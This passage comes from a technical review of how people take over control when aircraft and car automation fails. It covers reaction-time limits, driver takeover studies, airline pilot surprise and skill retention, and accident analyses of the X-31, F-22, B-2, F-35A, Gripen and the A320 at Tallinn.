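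Suppose a deviation doubles in two seconds in each of two aircraft, but b is 2 in the first and 0.5 in the second. This part of the response lags by half a second in the first and by two seconds in the second, so the second aircraft's pilot has to act much further in advance. The two aircraft would be equally safe by a standard based only on time to double.

Schuler and Dahl therefore proposed criteria that used more of these quantities, and others that treated the pilot and aircraft as one feedback loop. Turbulence and low sensitivity to the stick both worsened the pilots' ratings. Three pilots are too few to show how much pilots differ, and the simulator did not move, although the engineers also used existing flight-test data. Showing that the time to double is not enough on its own takes less evidence than setting a new numerical limit, because a few aircraft with the same time to double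 and clearly different ratings are sufficient.

### When the machine changes without warning

Participants in the critical tracking task know that the marker is unstable and will become more so. A pilot whose stabilising computer fails, however, was flying what felt like a stable aircraft a moment earlier. Allen and colleagues warned that their limits were too optimistic for people surprised by a sudden change.

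They quoted an earlier review that divided the response to such a change into phases. At first, people keep controlling the machine as if it had not changed. They then detect the change, identify how the machine now behaves and adapt to it, and finally refine their control. In laboratory experiments with simple changes, detection alone typically took 0.5 to 3 seconds. With more complicated dynamics it took several seconds, and it could take considerably longer if people had too little emergency training.

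These times rule out takeover when a machine diverges quickly. At the limit for an inexperienced operator, a deviation doubles every 0.35 seconds, so it grows to 2.7 times its original size during a detection time of 0.5 seconds and to about 400 times during 3 seconds. With the military figure of six seconds to double, it grows by only 6 per cent and 41 per cent over the same periods. A surprised pilot therefore still has an aircraft close to where it was, although the military figure may look very cautious beside the laboratory limit.

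Allen and colleagues also studied what happens when a car's rear wheels lock during hard braking. The locked wheels can no longer produce any sideways force, so the car becomes unstable in direction. For a typical front-wheel-drive car, the calculated time constant was 0.27 seconds at 40 miles an hour and 0.24 seconds at 60. Both are slightly shorter than well-practised vehicle operators can usually handle.

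In the researchers' model, a driver who kept steering as they had before the wheels locked lost control of the car, however strongly they responded to what they saw. To regain control, the driver had to respond differently to the feel of the car's rotation, stop making slow trimming corrections and look further down the road. Even then, only a narrow range of responses kept the car stable. But because the car is slowing down, the driver only has to keep it straight for about five seconds from 40 miles an hour.

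The researchers tested this on a closed course with a car whose brake balance they could change through a valve. Drivers approached at about 40 miles an hour and tried to stop within 180 feet, in a 12-foot-wide lane marked by cones. The researchers asked them to imagine that a car had pulled out or pedestrians had stepped into their path. Each driver made runs with the front brakes likely to lock first, with a moderate tendency for the rear brakes to lock, and with a strong tendency, in an order that varied between drivers. The car finished furthest from straight with the strong rear tendency, and closest to straight when the front brakes locked first.

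This is useful evidence from a real vehicle, but it understates the effect of surprise because the drivers knew they were taking part in braking tests and that the researchers were altering the car. They could also ease off the brakes to stop the wheels locking.

Van Ham's *Adaptive Manual Control* (2021), from Delft University of Technology, examined what makes a person notice that a machine has changed. Six trained participants followed a moving pitch target in a stationary simulator. During some runs the controlled system suddenly changed, and the participants pressed a button on the stick when they noticed. Earlier experiments had found that the full process of adapting took two to five seconds, depending on the change.

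Van Ham used the button presses to test an existing model, in which people detect a change when the error or its rate of change crosses a fixed limit. The model's limits came from experiments with a simulated vertical take-off aircraft that lost some of its automatic feedback. Only 1 per cent of the button presses agreed with those limits. A different rule, in which people notice a change once the error reaches about four times its usual variation, gave more realistic results.

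If that rule holds more widely, people will be slower to notice a failure in rough conditions. If an aircraft's nose normally wanders by half a degree, the pilot would not notice a failure until the nose had moved about 2 degrees. In the earlier example of an aircraft that doubles a deviation in 0.15 seconds, full control could not bring the nose back once it had moved more than 2 degrees. The rule comes from six people doing one task with much gentler dynamics than that aircraft's, so applying it to unstable aircraft is a hypothesis.

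### How long drivers take to respond

In all these experiments, the participants were already controlling the machine. Someone who has been supervising automation, or reading while it drives, is less prepared to take control. Most measurements of these takeovers come from drivers, because car makers already sell automation that depends on them. SAE International, which sets vehicle standards, calls a system Level 2 if it steers and controls speed while the driver supervises and remains responsible. At Level 3, the driver may do something else but has to take over when the car signals them to.

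In a typical experiment, a participant sits in a driving simulator while the automation drives. When the car approaches something it cannot handle, such as a blocked lane, it gives a takeover request, usually a sound, a light or a vibration. Researchers time how long the driver takes to steer, brake or switch the automation off. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 such studies of automation at Level 2 or above. It compares conditions within each study as well as averages across studies, which helps separate the effect of a condition from differences between laboratories.

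*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, reports mean takeover times from different studies that range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 76 metres in the average time and 550 metres in the longest. The range is so wide that designers have no single human takeover time to use.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* reports that drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included a sound or vibration rather than only a visual signal. They took longer if they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

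Drivers with plenty of time may choose to finish a sentence or check the mirrors before they take over, so the result for urgency does not show that shorter warnings are better. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguished drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so. Drivers who took a mean of four seconds after a long warning may not have needed that long, and those who took a mean of one second in an emergency may not have known what they were doing.

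Averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers matter most. Conditions with a longer mean takeover time also had a larger spread, so anything that slows the typical driver tends to slow the slowest drivers even more. For example, if the standard deviation were half the mean, raising the mean from two seconds to four would move a driver two standard deviations slower than average from four seconds to eight. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, emphasized that individual times could be much longer than the means in their data, and that collisions occur among the outliers. They also noted that the meta-analysis covered how long people took, not how well they acted afterwards.

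Takeover times from real roads look shorter. The 2025 review cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, with manufacturers' mean times ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. But such reports usually come from test drivers, whose job is to watch the car and expect it to fail. Their times are a poor basis for predicting how a customer will respond after months without a problem.

On real roads, there is often no takeover request from which to measure a driver's response time. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examines drivers of Level 2 cars who decided for themselves to intervene. The researchers had to measure how long before the car logged the automation's disengagement the driver first acted. A driver who spots a problem early and brakes gently has no takeover time in the usual sense, though this is probably the best kind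 of takeover. The researchers noted that time alone does not describe safety, because mental load and understanding of the situation also affect how well a driver takes over. Other studies measure how hard the driver brakes or swerves and how close the car comes to an obstacle.

### Failures that give no request

Automation can also fail silently, either by stopping without an alarm or by misreading the road and carrying on. The driver can then detect the failure only from the car's behaviour. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021), a survey of a decade of research, describes an experiment in which the automation switched off silently and 75 per cent of participants could not keep the car in its lane.

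A driver may have very little time to take over. Suppose a car enters a bend with a radius of 500 metres at 100 kilometres an hour, and the steering returns to straight ahead at that moment. The car's sideways distance from its proper path after t seconds is about v²t²/2R, where v is its speed and R is the radius of the bend. If there are 0.85 metres between the car and the edge of its lane, it crosses the line after about one second. On a straight road, with the same speed and gap, a car pointing half a degree off course would take about three and a half seconds to cross the line.

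The 75 per cent figure therefore applies only to the road, speed and moment of failure in that experiment. A driver who leaves the lane can still avoid a crash by steering back if the next lane is empty.

Distraction makes this worse. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) reviews experiments in which drivers busy with another task responded more slowly to silent failures of lane keeping and strayed out of the lane more often. In another experiment, drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving manually. The driver, the car and the hazard were the same in both cases, so the delay comes from having handed over the task.

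Watching the road isn't always enough to make drivers take over, either. Victor and colleagues reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) that 21 of 76 drivers on a test track crashed into an object in their path while looking at it. The automation had worked reliably up to then. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits. These drivers seem to have seen the object and expected the car to deal with it, which a camera that checks where the driver is looking could not have detected.

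Experimenters find it hard to reproduce that kind of trust in a short session. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the automation failed silently in every automated trial, and the car would hit a motorcycle unless the driver intervened. The researchers varied the motorcycle's position so that participants could not learn where to look. But they told participants that the system was in development and might cause collisions, and after the first trial or two anyone would expect a failure. This design can show how people supervise a system they distrust, but the participants were probably more vigilant than someone whose car has worked for a year would be.

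### Airline pilots' surprise and loss of skill

Airline pilots regularly train for failures, so studying them can show whether training removes these problems. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots on three abnormal events from their regular training. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly when the events were presented in the familiar way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same events came unexpectedly. Pilots who know that an engine is about to fail practise dealing with the failure but not recognising it.

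Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) found a similar effect in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. Twenty pilots practised recovering from a stall, in which the wing loses lift because it meets the air at too steep an angle. They then faced both expected and unexpected stalls. They had more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them, even though they had practised it shortly before.

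Skill loss is a separate problem, and it affects some skills more than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' control of the aircraft and scanning of the instruments were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. The pilots had more frequent and more serious difficulties with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

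These findings only partly support the audience member who said at the Flight Safety Foundation's discussion that crews get too little chance to maintain their manual skills. Pilots seem to keep those skills better than people fear. But a crew usually takes over because something has gone wrong, and they then need to recognise a failed instrument and know where the aircraft is. The study covered only 16 pilots and one type of aircraft, so it cannot show how common these difficulties are across the industry. The pilots had also all learned to fly before relying on automation, so the study provides little evidence about pilots who have done less manual flying from the start.

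### What simulators cannot show

Simulators let experimenters repeat failures that would be too dangerous or too rare to study otherwise, but they can bias the results in either direction. A simulator that stays still removes the sensation of an aircraft starting to pitch or a car starting to slide, which might have alerted the person sooner. On the other hand, participants know that something is likely to happen within the hour and that nobody will get hurt. Since expectation improves airline pilots' performance so much, people probably notice and respond faster in the laboratory than they would in a rare failure in service.

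Real-vehicle tests solve the first problem but leave much of the second. The locked-wheel tests used a real car, but the drivers expected to brake hard at the cones. Records of ordinary driving avoid both problems, but they contain so few severe failures that researchers mostly learn about routine interventions. None of these methods alone can therefore give a trustworthy probability that an unprepared person will recover from a rare failure.

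### Whether training and better warnings help

Practice extends the limit of continuous control, as the difference between inexperienced and well-practised people shows. But it cannot remove the time that eyes, brain and muscles take to respond, so at most it would bring the pilot of an X-29 to the edge of control.

Training helps more when the machine diverges slowly. Drivers respond sooner once they have experienced a takeover, but this result comes from repeated takeovers in one session and does not show how long the benefit lasts. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) found that pilots who had practised with varied and unpredictable scenarios coped better with a later surprise problem than pilots who had practised with predictable ones.

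Warnings also help, provided the automation can detect that it has failed. An earlier request to take over gives a distracted driver time to look up and understand the road.

A display that shows what the automation is about to do can help even when the failure is silent, because the driver can compare the plan with the road. If the car projects its planned path onto the windscreen and the path runs through a motorcycle, the driver can see the mistake before the car begins to make it. *From Awareness to Intent* cites an experiment in which projecting the planned path improved drivers' responses to silent failures. The paper's review also found very few studies of ways to reduce the danger of silent failures, and most of those used simple hazards.

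## Combat aircraft lost after flight-control failures

Accident investigators study rare failures that experimenters struggle to reproduce, involving people who did not know a failure was coming. They can use recorded data and the pilot's account. The loss of an X-31 research aircraft on 19 January 1995 is unusually well documented. The aircraft crashed even though its computers and control surfaces worked and its pilot had a backup mode that would probably have saved it.

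### How the X-31 crashed

The United States and Germany built two X-31s to explore how a fighter could manoeuvre at a steep angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. The design was inherently unstable and relied on air data from a single source to stay stable, according to NASA's *Single-string Pitot-static Air Data in Inherently Unstable Aircraft* (1995).

That source was a probe on the nose. An aircraft measures its airspeed by comparing the pressure in a forward-facing tube, called a pitot tube, with the pressure of the surrounding air. At low speeds, the difference is approximately

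p_total − p_static ≈ ½ρ₀V²

where V is the airspeed that the pilot reads and ρ₀ is the density of air at sea level. If ice blocks the tube, the instruments show a false speed.

The X-31's original probe had a heater to prevent this. In 1993, engineers replaced it with a Kiel probe, whose shrouded tip gave better readings at steep angles. NASA's *Flying Beyond the Stall*, a history of the programme, reports that they chose an unheated one to avoid waiting for a heated version to be made. Icing seemed unlikely in the dry air over Edwards Air Force Base in California. Nobody realised that the new probe's shape also made it more likely to ice up.

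*Breaking the Mishap Chain* (Merlin, Bendrick and Holland, 2012) draws on the official accident report to explain why the pilots did not know about the change. An engineer had drafted a notice about the unheated probe, but it went missing before publication. The cockpit switch was still marked "Pitot heat", with no label to show that it did nothing. Four of the five active X-31 pilots believed the heater worked.

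One of them was Karl-Heinz Lang, an experienced German test pilot who had flown the X-31 more than 100 times. The accident happened on a routine data-gathering mission, the last planned for that aircraft. The air was unusually moist, and he was flying just below a layer of cloud at about 23,000 feet. He switched on the pitot heat and asked the control room to remind him to turn it off later. An engineer there said that the probe had no heater, but the test conductor, who spoke to the pilot, did not pass this on immediately.

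Lang then read out an airspeed of 207 knots at an angle of attack of 20 degrees. At that angle the aircraft should have been flying at about 135 to 140 knots. He noticed the figure but carried on with the test. Next he tried a device that moved the control surfaces automatically but worked only below 200 knots. It did nothing, a second sign that the computers had the wrong airspeed.

Two other checks were available. A small standby indicator near Lang's right knee took its reading from a separate tube, but he did not look at it. The pilot of the accompanying F/A-18 could have compared airspeeds, but he could not hear Lang's remarks. The team had switched off the relay that carried them because it filled his headset with static.

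### From a false airspeed to loss of control

The reading fell as Lang descended to land, which may have convinced him that the heater was clearing the ice. Merlin and colleagues attribute the fall to the rising pressure of the surrounding air.

If ice sealed the tube completely at 20,000 feet when the instruments showed 207 knots, the trapped pressure would exceed the outside pressure by about 6,900 pascals. At around that height, the outside pressure rises by nearly 7 pascals for each metre of descent, so after about 1,000 metres the instruments would show less than 50 knots, whatever the aircraft's real speed. The X-31's probe was only partly blocked, so its readings would not have followed this calculation exactly.

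By the end, the computers were using an airspeed that varied between 48 and 100 knots, while the aircraft was flying at about 170. A control surface has less effect in slower air, so the control law raised the gain at low speeds, moving the surfaces further.

If the gain is inversely proportional to the pressure difference, a false reading of 100 knots makes the corrections too strong by a factor of (170/100)², or about 2.9. At 48 knots the factor is about 12.5. Both errors would exceed the usual military gain margin of a factor of two. The X-31's control law also used altitude and angle of attack, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why the aircraft began to overcorrect.

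The test conductor finally told Lang that the heater might not be connected. Lang replied sarcastically. A warning tone sounded two seconds later according to NASA's history, or four according to Merlin and colleagues. The nose pitched up violently. Lang pushed the stick fully forward, but the nose kept rising until it was 20 degrees past vertical. He ejected ten seconds after the tone and landed hard enough to injure his back.

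As the ice melted, the computers received better data and the empty aircraft began to steady. NASA's history describes it as stable before it hit the ground, while NASA's *X-31 Enhanced Fighter Maneuverability Demonstrator* describes it as alternating between erratic and briefly controlled flight. Either way, the computers could still control the aircraft once they had the right airspeed.

### The backup mode that could have saved it

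The X-31 had three backup modes for failed sensors. One of them, R3, was for air-data failures. It replaced the changing gains with a fixed set that worked from 450 knots down to landing speed. The pilot selected it by lifting a guard and pressing a button.

The evidence that R3 would have worked is strong. Air-data computers had failed several times early in the programme, and pilots had landed uneventfully in R3. Merlin and colleagues concluded that Lang could have used it at any time before he lost control. Levine reports in *X-31's loss* that John Bosworth, NASA's chief engineer for the project, also thought it could have saved the aircraft. A few months after the crash, Jeziorski quoted a source close to the programme in *Flight International* who said the same.

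This is slightly less certain because R3 had two sets of gains, and the computers initially chose between them using the last airspeed they had accepted as valid, which would have been false. However, a reading that was too low would presumably have led them to choose the low-speed set, and 170 knots was the X-31's normal approach speed. The pilot could also switch between the two sets.

Lang therefore only had to tell the computers to stop using the airspeed; he did not have to fly an unstable aircraft by hand. But the button for R3 normally lit up when the computers detected a failure, and this time they had not detected one.

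The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact* (2024) includes slides by David Webber, an X-31 test conductor who was taking notes in the control room that day. He estimated that the team had two minutes to solve the problem. They had no published procedure for selecting R3 without an alert, and pilots did not train to select it except when a test required it. Pilots normally discussed any mode change with the control room first. By contrast, X-29 pilots routinely flew in that aircraft's backup modes.

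Although two minutes is much longer than the ten seconds between the warning and the ejection, Lang spent most of that time believing he had already dealt with the ice. He had only a few seconds left after the test conductor corrected him.

### Why four computers did not detect the error

The X-31 had four flight control computers and two air-data computers. The system could detect an air-data fault only if the two air-data computers disagreed. Both received the same false pressure from a single probe, so they agreed and the system did not detect the fault. As Bosworth explained, the air data was redundant electronically but not mechanically.

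Before the X-31 first flew, engineers fed false pressures into a simulator that used real flight hardware, and the simulated aircraft pitched out of control. According to Merlin and colleagues, the engineers did not file a formal problem report because they thought that only something sudden and obvious, such as a bird strike, could cause such a failure. They calculated that the pilot would have time to select R3, but did not check this with the people who would run the flights.

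The written safety analyses were also wrong. In 1989, analysts listed a blocked pitot tube as a possible cause of false airspeed readings but assumed that the system would switch to a backup mode. A 1992 NASA study treated the hazard as an accepted risk for similar reasons. Merlin and colleagues call this automation bias, meaning too much trust in an automated system's abilities. The term usually describes operators, but here it also applies to the analysts who were supposed to find the system's weaknesses.

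The accident board did not blame Lang for failing to realise that the heater was off, since nobody had given him the information he needed. Some members of the test team found the report too lenient about how the team had conducted the flight. They thought a 70-knot airspeed error in icing conditions was reason enough to stop the test, whatever anyone believed about the heater.

Engineers changed the second X-31 before it flew again to address both the false data and the pilot's difficulty in recognising it. They fitted a heated probe, moved the standby airspeed into the pilot's normal view and restored the relay to the accompanying pilot. They also added monitors that requested a backup mode if data from a single source looked wrong. Pilots could now select a backup mode without consulting the control room.

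### The F-22 at Nellis

The pilot of an F-22 that crashed at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada on 20 December 2004 had far less time. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation, F/A-22 S/N 00-4014* describes uncommanded yawing and rolling that began as soon as the aircraft left the ground and grew steadily more violent. FlightGlobal reported that the aircraft crashed 11 seconds after take-off. The pilot ejected when it was nearly upside down and suffered only minor injuries.

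The F-22 has three rate sensor assemblies, which measure how the aircraft is pitching, rolling and yawing. All three had failed after briefly losing power, and the aircraft cannot be flown without them, according to Air Combat Command's *F/A-22 accident report released*. FlightGlobal reported that the pilot had shut down the engines during a maintenance check before the flight. He believed the auxiliary power unit, a small separate engine, would keep the flight controls powered throughout. The accident board attributed his mistake to ambiguous wording in the aircraft's documentation.

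*Details of F/A-22 crash December 2004* (Ladkin, 2005) summarised a *Flight International* report that a momentary loss of power could put the sensors into a test mode, in which they froze. If that happened, the sensors were working as programmed. The three sensor assemblies shared this behaviour and lost power together, so having three did not help.

Once in the air, the pilot could do nothing useful except eject. The pilot could not fly the aircraft by hand because the computers could no longer measure the movements they had to correct. But the failure had happened on the ground, so testing the sensors after the engines restarted might have revealed it.

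### The B-2 on Guam

The crew of a B-2 bomber had a similar problem on 23 February 2008, when they took off from Andersen Air Force Base on Guam. According to the Air Force's accident investigation, moisture had got into three of the 24 sensors that measured air pressure on the outside of the aircraft. Maintenance staff calibrated the wet sensors, and the system added a correction for the moisture. Heat later dried the sensors, but the correction remained and made their readings wrong.

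The instruments therefore showed too high an airspeed, and the bomber took off about 12 knots slower than the crew believed. The computers also calculated that the nose was too low relative to the airflow, and raised it to about 30 degrees. The aircraft lost speed and stalled, and both pilots ejected.

Moisture in a few of the 24 sensors was enough to make the computers' calculations wrong. The crew could do little at that height and speed, but here too the problem could have been prevented on the ground. Some crews and maintenance staff knew that turning on the sensor heat before calibration would dry out the moisture. This was never added to the official procedure, so, as with the X-31's missing heater, the people who needed the information did not have it.

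### The F-35A at Eielson

The pilot of an F-35A that crashed at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska on 28 January 2025 had much longer to work on the problem. Water had contaminated the hydraulic fluid in the landing gear and frozen, leaving the nose wheel pointing to one side. According to the Air Force's accident report, the pilot stayed in the air and spent about 50 minutes on a conference call with engineers from Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer. The aircraft was controllable throughout the call.

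They tried to straighten the nose wheel with touch-and-go landings, touching the runway and taking off again. This did not work, and ice also kept the main landing gear from extending fully after it touched the ground. Sensors in the gear use this extension to detect whether the aircraft's weight is on its wheels.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Contaminated Hydraulic Fluid, Ice Led to Fiery F-35 Crash in Alaska* reports that after the second attempt, the left landing gear could no longer extend fully, so its sensor also indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. Because all the sensors now gave the same reading, the computers switched from the control laws for flight to those for the ground while the aircraft was flying at more than 250 miles an hour. The aircraft began to oscillate and stopped responding properly, and the pilot ejected.

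Requiring the sensors to agree protects against a single faulty sensor. This requirement kept the aircraft in flight mode after the first attempt, but it failed once ice had affected the landing gear on both sides.

Unlike the pilots at Nellis and on Guam, this pilot had better options in the air. Guidance from 2024 had warned of this sensor problem in extreme cold, and the accident board thought that if the people on the call had consulted it, they would probably have advised a full-stop landing or a planned ejection instead of a second touch-and-go. The extra time did not help because everyone was working on the nose wheel, and the attempt to fix it caused the more dangerous fault.

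### The Gripen crashes

In the two Gripen crashes, the computers had valid data and were in the right mode. A prototype crashed while landing at Linköping, Sweden, on 2 February 1989, and a production aircraft crashed during a low-level display over Stockholm on 8 August 1993. Lars Rådeström was flying both times and survived. Engineers call the problem a pilot-induced oscillation, although the name puts too much of the blame on the pilot. The pilot and the control system each respond to the aircraft's movement, and their combined corrections arrive late enough to make the movement worse.

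Limits on how fast the control surfaces can move make such oscillations more likely. Suppose the pilot and control system together command a surface to swing by an angle A each way, at a frequency ω, but it can turn no faster than R. If the command is much too fast for it, the surface moves back and forth at its top speed and reaches only

B = πR / 2ω

It also reverses late, by a time of

(1/ω) arccos(B/A)

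Suppose, with illustrative figures rather than the Gripen's own, that a control surface can move at most 50 degrees a second and the command is to swing 20 degrees each way, once a second. The surface reaches only 12.5 degrees each way and reverses about 0.14 seconds late. If the pilot sees too little response and pushes harder, raising the command to 30 degrees, the surface still reaches only 12.5 degrees, but the delay grows to about 0.18 seconds. That is almost as long as the fifth of a second an attentive pilot takes to respond.

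Redundancy cannot help with this, because every channel runs the same control law and the control surfaces have the same speed limit. The usual advice in this kind of oscillation is to let go of the stick or hold it still. That might have worked at a safe height, but Rådeström was close to the ground both times and had only seconds.

The Swedish investigation of the 1993 crash found that the manufacturer and the military customer had known that large, rapid stick movements could cause such an oscillation, but had thought it so unlikely that they did not tell the pilots. Saab later changed the control system to reduce the delay that occurs when the control surfaces reach their maximum speed.

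### What the accidents have in common

| Aircraft | What failed | Did redundancy help? | Time available | Could pilot action have worked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-31, 1995 | Ice in the only main air-data probe; gains became too high | No; both air-data computers used the same probe | About 2 minutes from the first signs; 10 seconds from warning to ejection | Yes, by selecting R3 before control was lost |
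| F-22, 2004 | Power interruption disabled the rate sensors | No; all three failed together | Less than 11 seconds in the air | Not in the air; a check before take-off might have worked |
| B-2, 2008 | Wrong calibration of damp air-pressure sensors | No; the few bad sensors still misled the computers | Seconds after lift-off | Almost certainly not in the air; drying the sensors before calibration would have worked |
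| F-35A, 2025 | Ice in the landing gear; switch to ground control laws in flight | Only until ice affected both sides | About 50 minutes on the call; seconds after the switch | Yes, by avoiding the second touch-and-go |
| Gripen, 1989 | Oscillation between pilot and control system during landing | No; every channel used the same control law | Seconds | Doubtful so close to the ground |
| Gripen, 1993 | The same kind of oscillation, with surfaces at their maximum speed | No, for the same reason | Seconds | Possibly, by releasing the stick, but height was very limited |

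In four of these six accidents, the automation did what its designers had programmed it to do, but with false or missing data or in the wrong mode. The X-31 and B-2 computers used false air data, and the F-35A's computers used the wrong control laws. The F-22 is a less clear example because its computers lost their data altogether, though the sensors had apparently entered test mode as programmed. The two Gripen crashes were different because the weakness was in the control law and the limits of the control surfaces.

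"Worked as designed" is also a loose description, since software nearly always runs as coded. The accidents involved physical faults, including ice, moisture and an interrupted power supply, but none involved the random breakdown of a single computer.

A list of crashes mostly contains the failures that redundancy could not stop, such as common-cause failures. This is partly because when one computer breaks down, the others usually outvote it and the aircraft lands safely, so the failure does not appear in the list. The list therefore does not show that redundant computers are useless or that individual computers rarely fail.

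The table also shows that when pilots have time matters more than how much they have. Once the aircraft began to diverge, every pilot had only seconds, and none recovered. The X-31 and F-35A pilots had useful time before that, while their aircraft were still flying normally. But normal flight made the problems harder to recognise, and both teams misunderstood what was wrong. A warning that identified the false measurement would probably have helped the X-31 pilot more than a better way of flying by hand.

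### What selected accidents cannot show

These six accidents cannot show how often flight controls fail. Estimating that rate would require knowing how many hours similar aircraft flew and how many failures ended safely. The X-31's earlier air-data failures, which ended in ordinary landings, would not appear in a list of crashes. Nine days after the Eielson crash, another F-35A at the same base had a similar icing problem and landed safely. A study that included only the first aircraft would make the fault look more dangerous than it was.

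A single crash gives only a rough estimate of the crash rate, even when the number of flights is known. Levine reports that the X-31 programme had flown 523 successful research missions before the accident. If every flight carried the same risk, one loss in 524 flights would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about one in 94 and one in 21,000. Equal risk is also doubtful, because most of those flights took place in dry air, where the missing heater did not matter.

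The choice of accidents also depends on what armed forces publish, and many details of such accidents never become public. In May 2020, in a case that resembles the others, an F-22 became increasingly unsteady after take-off and would not turn left. The pilot ejected, and the aircraft crashed in Florida. The Air Force at first blamed a badly managed wash. Air Force Times' *Human error, tech glitches and tape caused May 2020 F-22 crash* (2022) gave a fuller account after the newspaper obtained a redacted inquiry through a freedom of information request. The inquiry found a combination of maintenance, pilot and technology errors, along with a stray piece of tape.

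Hindsight also affects judgements of what a pilot could have done. Ken Szalai, who directed the NASA centre when the X-31 crashed, said the warning signs were much easier to recognise afterwards. Investigators know the 207-knot reading was the important clue, but Lang heard and saw it among many other things during a busy flight. There is good evidence that selecting R3 would have saved the aircraft, but it does not show how likely a typical pilot would have been to select it.

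## Airliners in which crews tried to take over

An airliner such as the Airbus A320 is fly-by-wire like the F-16, but its crew can still fly it after losing every computer that controls pitch. A crew near Tallinn lost all of them in 2018 and landed with two minor injuries. Other crews have crashed with far more control left, so the outcome does not depend only on how much control survives a failure.

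### From normal law to mechanical backup

The elevators and the horizontal stabiliser, both at the tail, control an A320's pitch. The elevators make quick changes. The stabiliser tilts slowly so that the elevators don't have to stay deflected, an adjustment called trim. Two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) normally control both surfaces. If both ELACs stop controlling them, two spoiler elevator computers (SECs) can take over. A trim wheel beside each pilot also moves the stabiliser through a mechanical linkage, and it overrides the computers.

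The Estonian Safety Investigation Bureau's *Accident, Loss of Control with Airbus A320-214 near Tallinn Airport on 28.02.2018* (2019) describes the control laws that the aircraft uses as failures accumulate. In normal law, the sidestick commands a load factor, which is lift divided by weight, felt on board as g. The computers trim the aircraft and limit its attitude, load factor, speed and angle of attack, however hard the pilot pulls.

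| Control law | What the sidestick does in pitch | Protections | Trim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Commands a load factor | Full | Automatic |
| Alternate | Commands a load factor until the landing gear is down, then works as in direct law | Reduced or none | Usually automatic |
| Direct | Moves the elevators in proportion to the stick | None | By hand |
| Mechanical backup | Nothing | None | The trim wheel is the main pitch control |

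With each step the pilot loses automatic help but also depends on fewer measurements. In alternate law the pilot can stall the aircraft, but false data is also less likely to trigger a protection. In direct law the control surfaces move directly with the pilot's stick, and the pilot has to trim manually. In full mechanical backup, the pilot controls pitch with the trim wheel and engine thrust, and direction with the rudder pedals. The backup still needs hydraulic pressure to move the stabiliser.

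Pitch, roll and yaw degrade separately, so an aircraft can be in mechanical backup in pitch while the sidestick still works in roll.

### Why a stable airframe makes the backup usable

A trim wheel works on an airliner because the airframe has positive stability, which holds the angle of attack roughly constant after a small disturbance and leaves only slow motion to correct. A trim wheel is too slow to stop a divergence that doubles in a fraction of a second.

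Suppose the aircraft is flying level at speed V₀ and a disturbance lifts it by a height z. It trades speed for height, so V² = V₀² − 2gz. At a constant angle of attack, lift is proportional to V², so it falls short of the weight by a fraction 2gz/V₀². The aircraft then accelerates back towards its original height:

d²z/dt² = −(2g²/V₀²) z

The result is a gentle rise and fall, which engineers call the phugoid, with a period of

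T = √2 πV₀/g

At 155 knots, or about 80 metres a second, the period is about 36 seconds. This calculation ignores drag and changes in thrust, but a pilot would still have several seconds to make each correction.

Airbus made three test flights, which included an approach and landing in full mechanical backup, and judged the aircraft "controllable with reasonable work-load including flare", though its test pilots knew in advance what they would be doing. Airbus recommends that pilots learning to fly the A320 practise backup control while cruising, but considered the failure too unlikely to justify training for it during approach and landing.

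### Tallinn, February 2018

On 28 February 2018, an instructor with 13,500 hours on the A320 was teaching students to land and take off again without stopping. Seven people were on board, including a safety pilot (a second qualified pilot) and an inspector.

After each touchdown, the computers reset the stabiliser to zero. The instructor held the trim wheel to stop the stabiliser at the right setting for take-off, as Airbus's procedure allowed. An override mechanism should then have signalled to the computers that a pilot had taken over. On this aircraft it sometimes failed to trigger its switches, probably because the oil inside was almost twice as thick as the specification allowed, although the Estonian Safety Investigation Bureau could not confirm this by experiment. Without that signal, the ELAC in command could not distinguish the instructor holding the wheel from a runaway stabiliser,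 so it gave up pitch control.

The crew reset the ELACs nine times during the day, but they did not reset ELAC 1 after one fault, which none of them remembered seeing. A pitch fault in a single ELAC sounds no chime, and the system holds back the message until the aircraft has climbed to 1,500 feet. The students therefore flew for more than an hour with only one ELAC able to control pitch.

ELAC 2 dropped out during the last touch-and-go, at 15:05:05, and SEC 2 took over. The left main wheels had bounced for about a second on landing. Each SEC has a command channel and a monitoring channel, which run on separate clocks. If one main landing gear is off the ground for more than 1.02 seconds, a channel switches to its rules for flight. One channel measured the bounce as longer than that and the other did not, so they calculated conflicting elevator movements. SEC 2 detected the conflict as a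 fault and released the elevators. SEC 1, which had received the same landing-gear data, also released them. Engineers later examined the four computers and found no defect that explained the accident.

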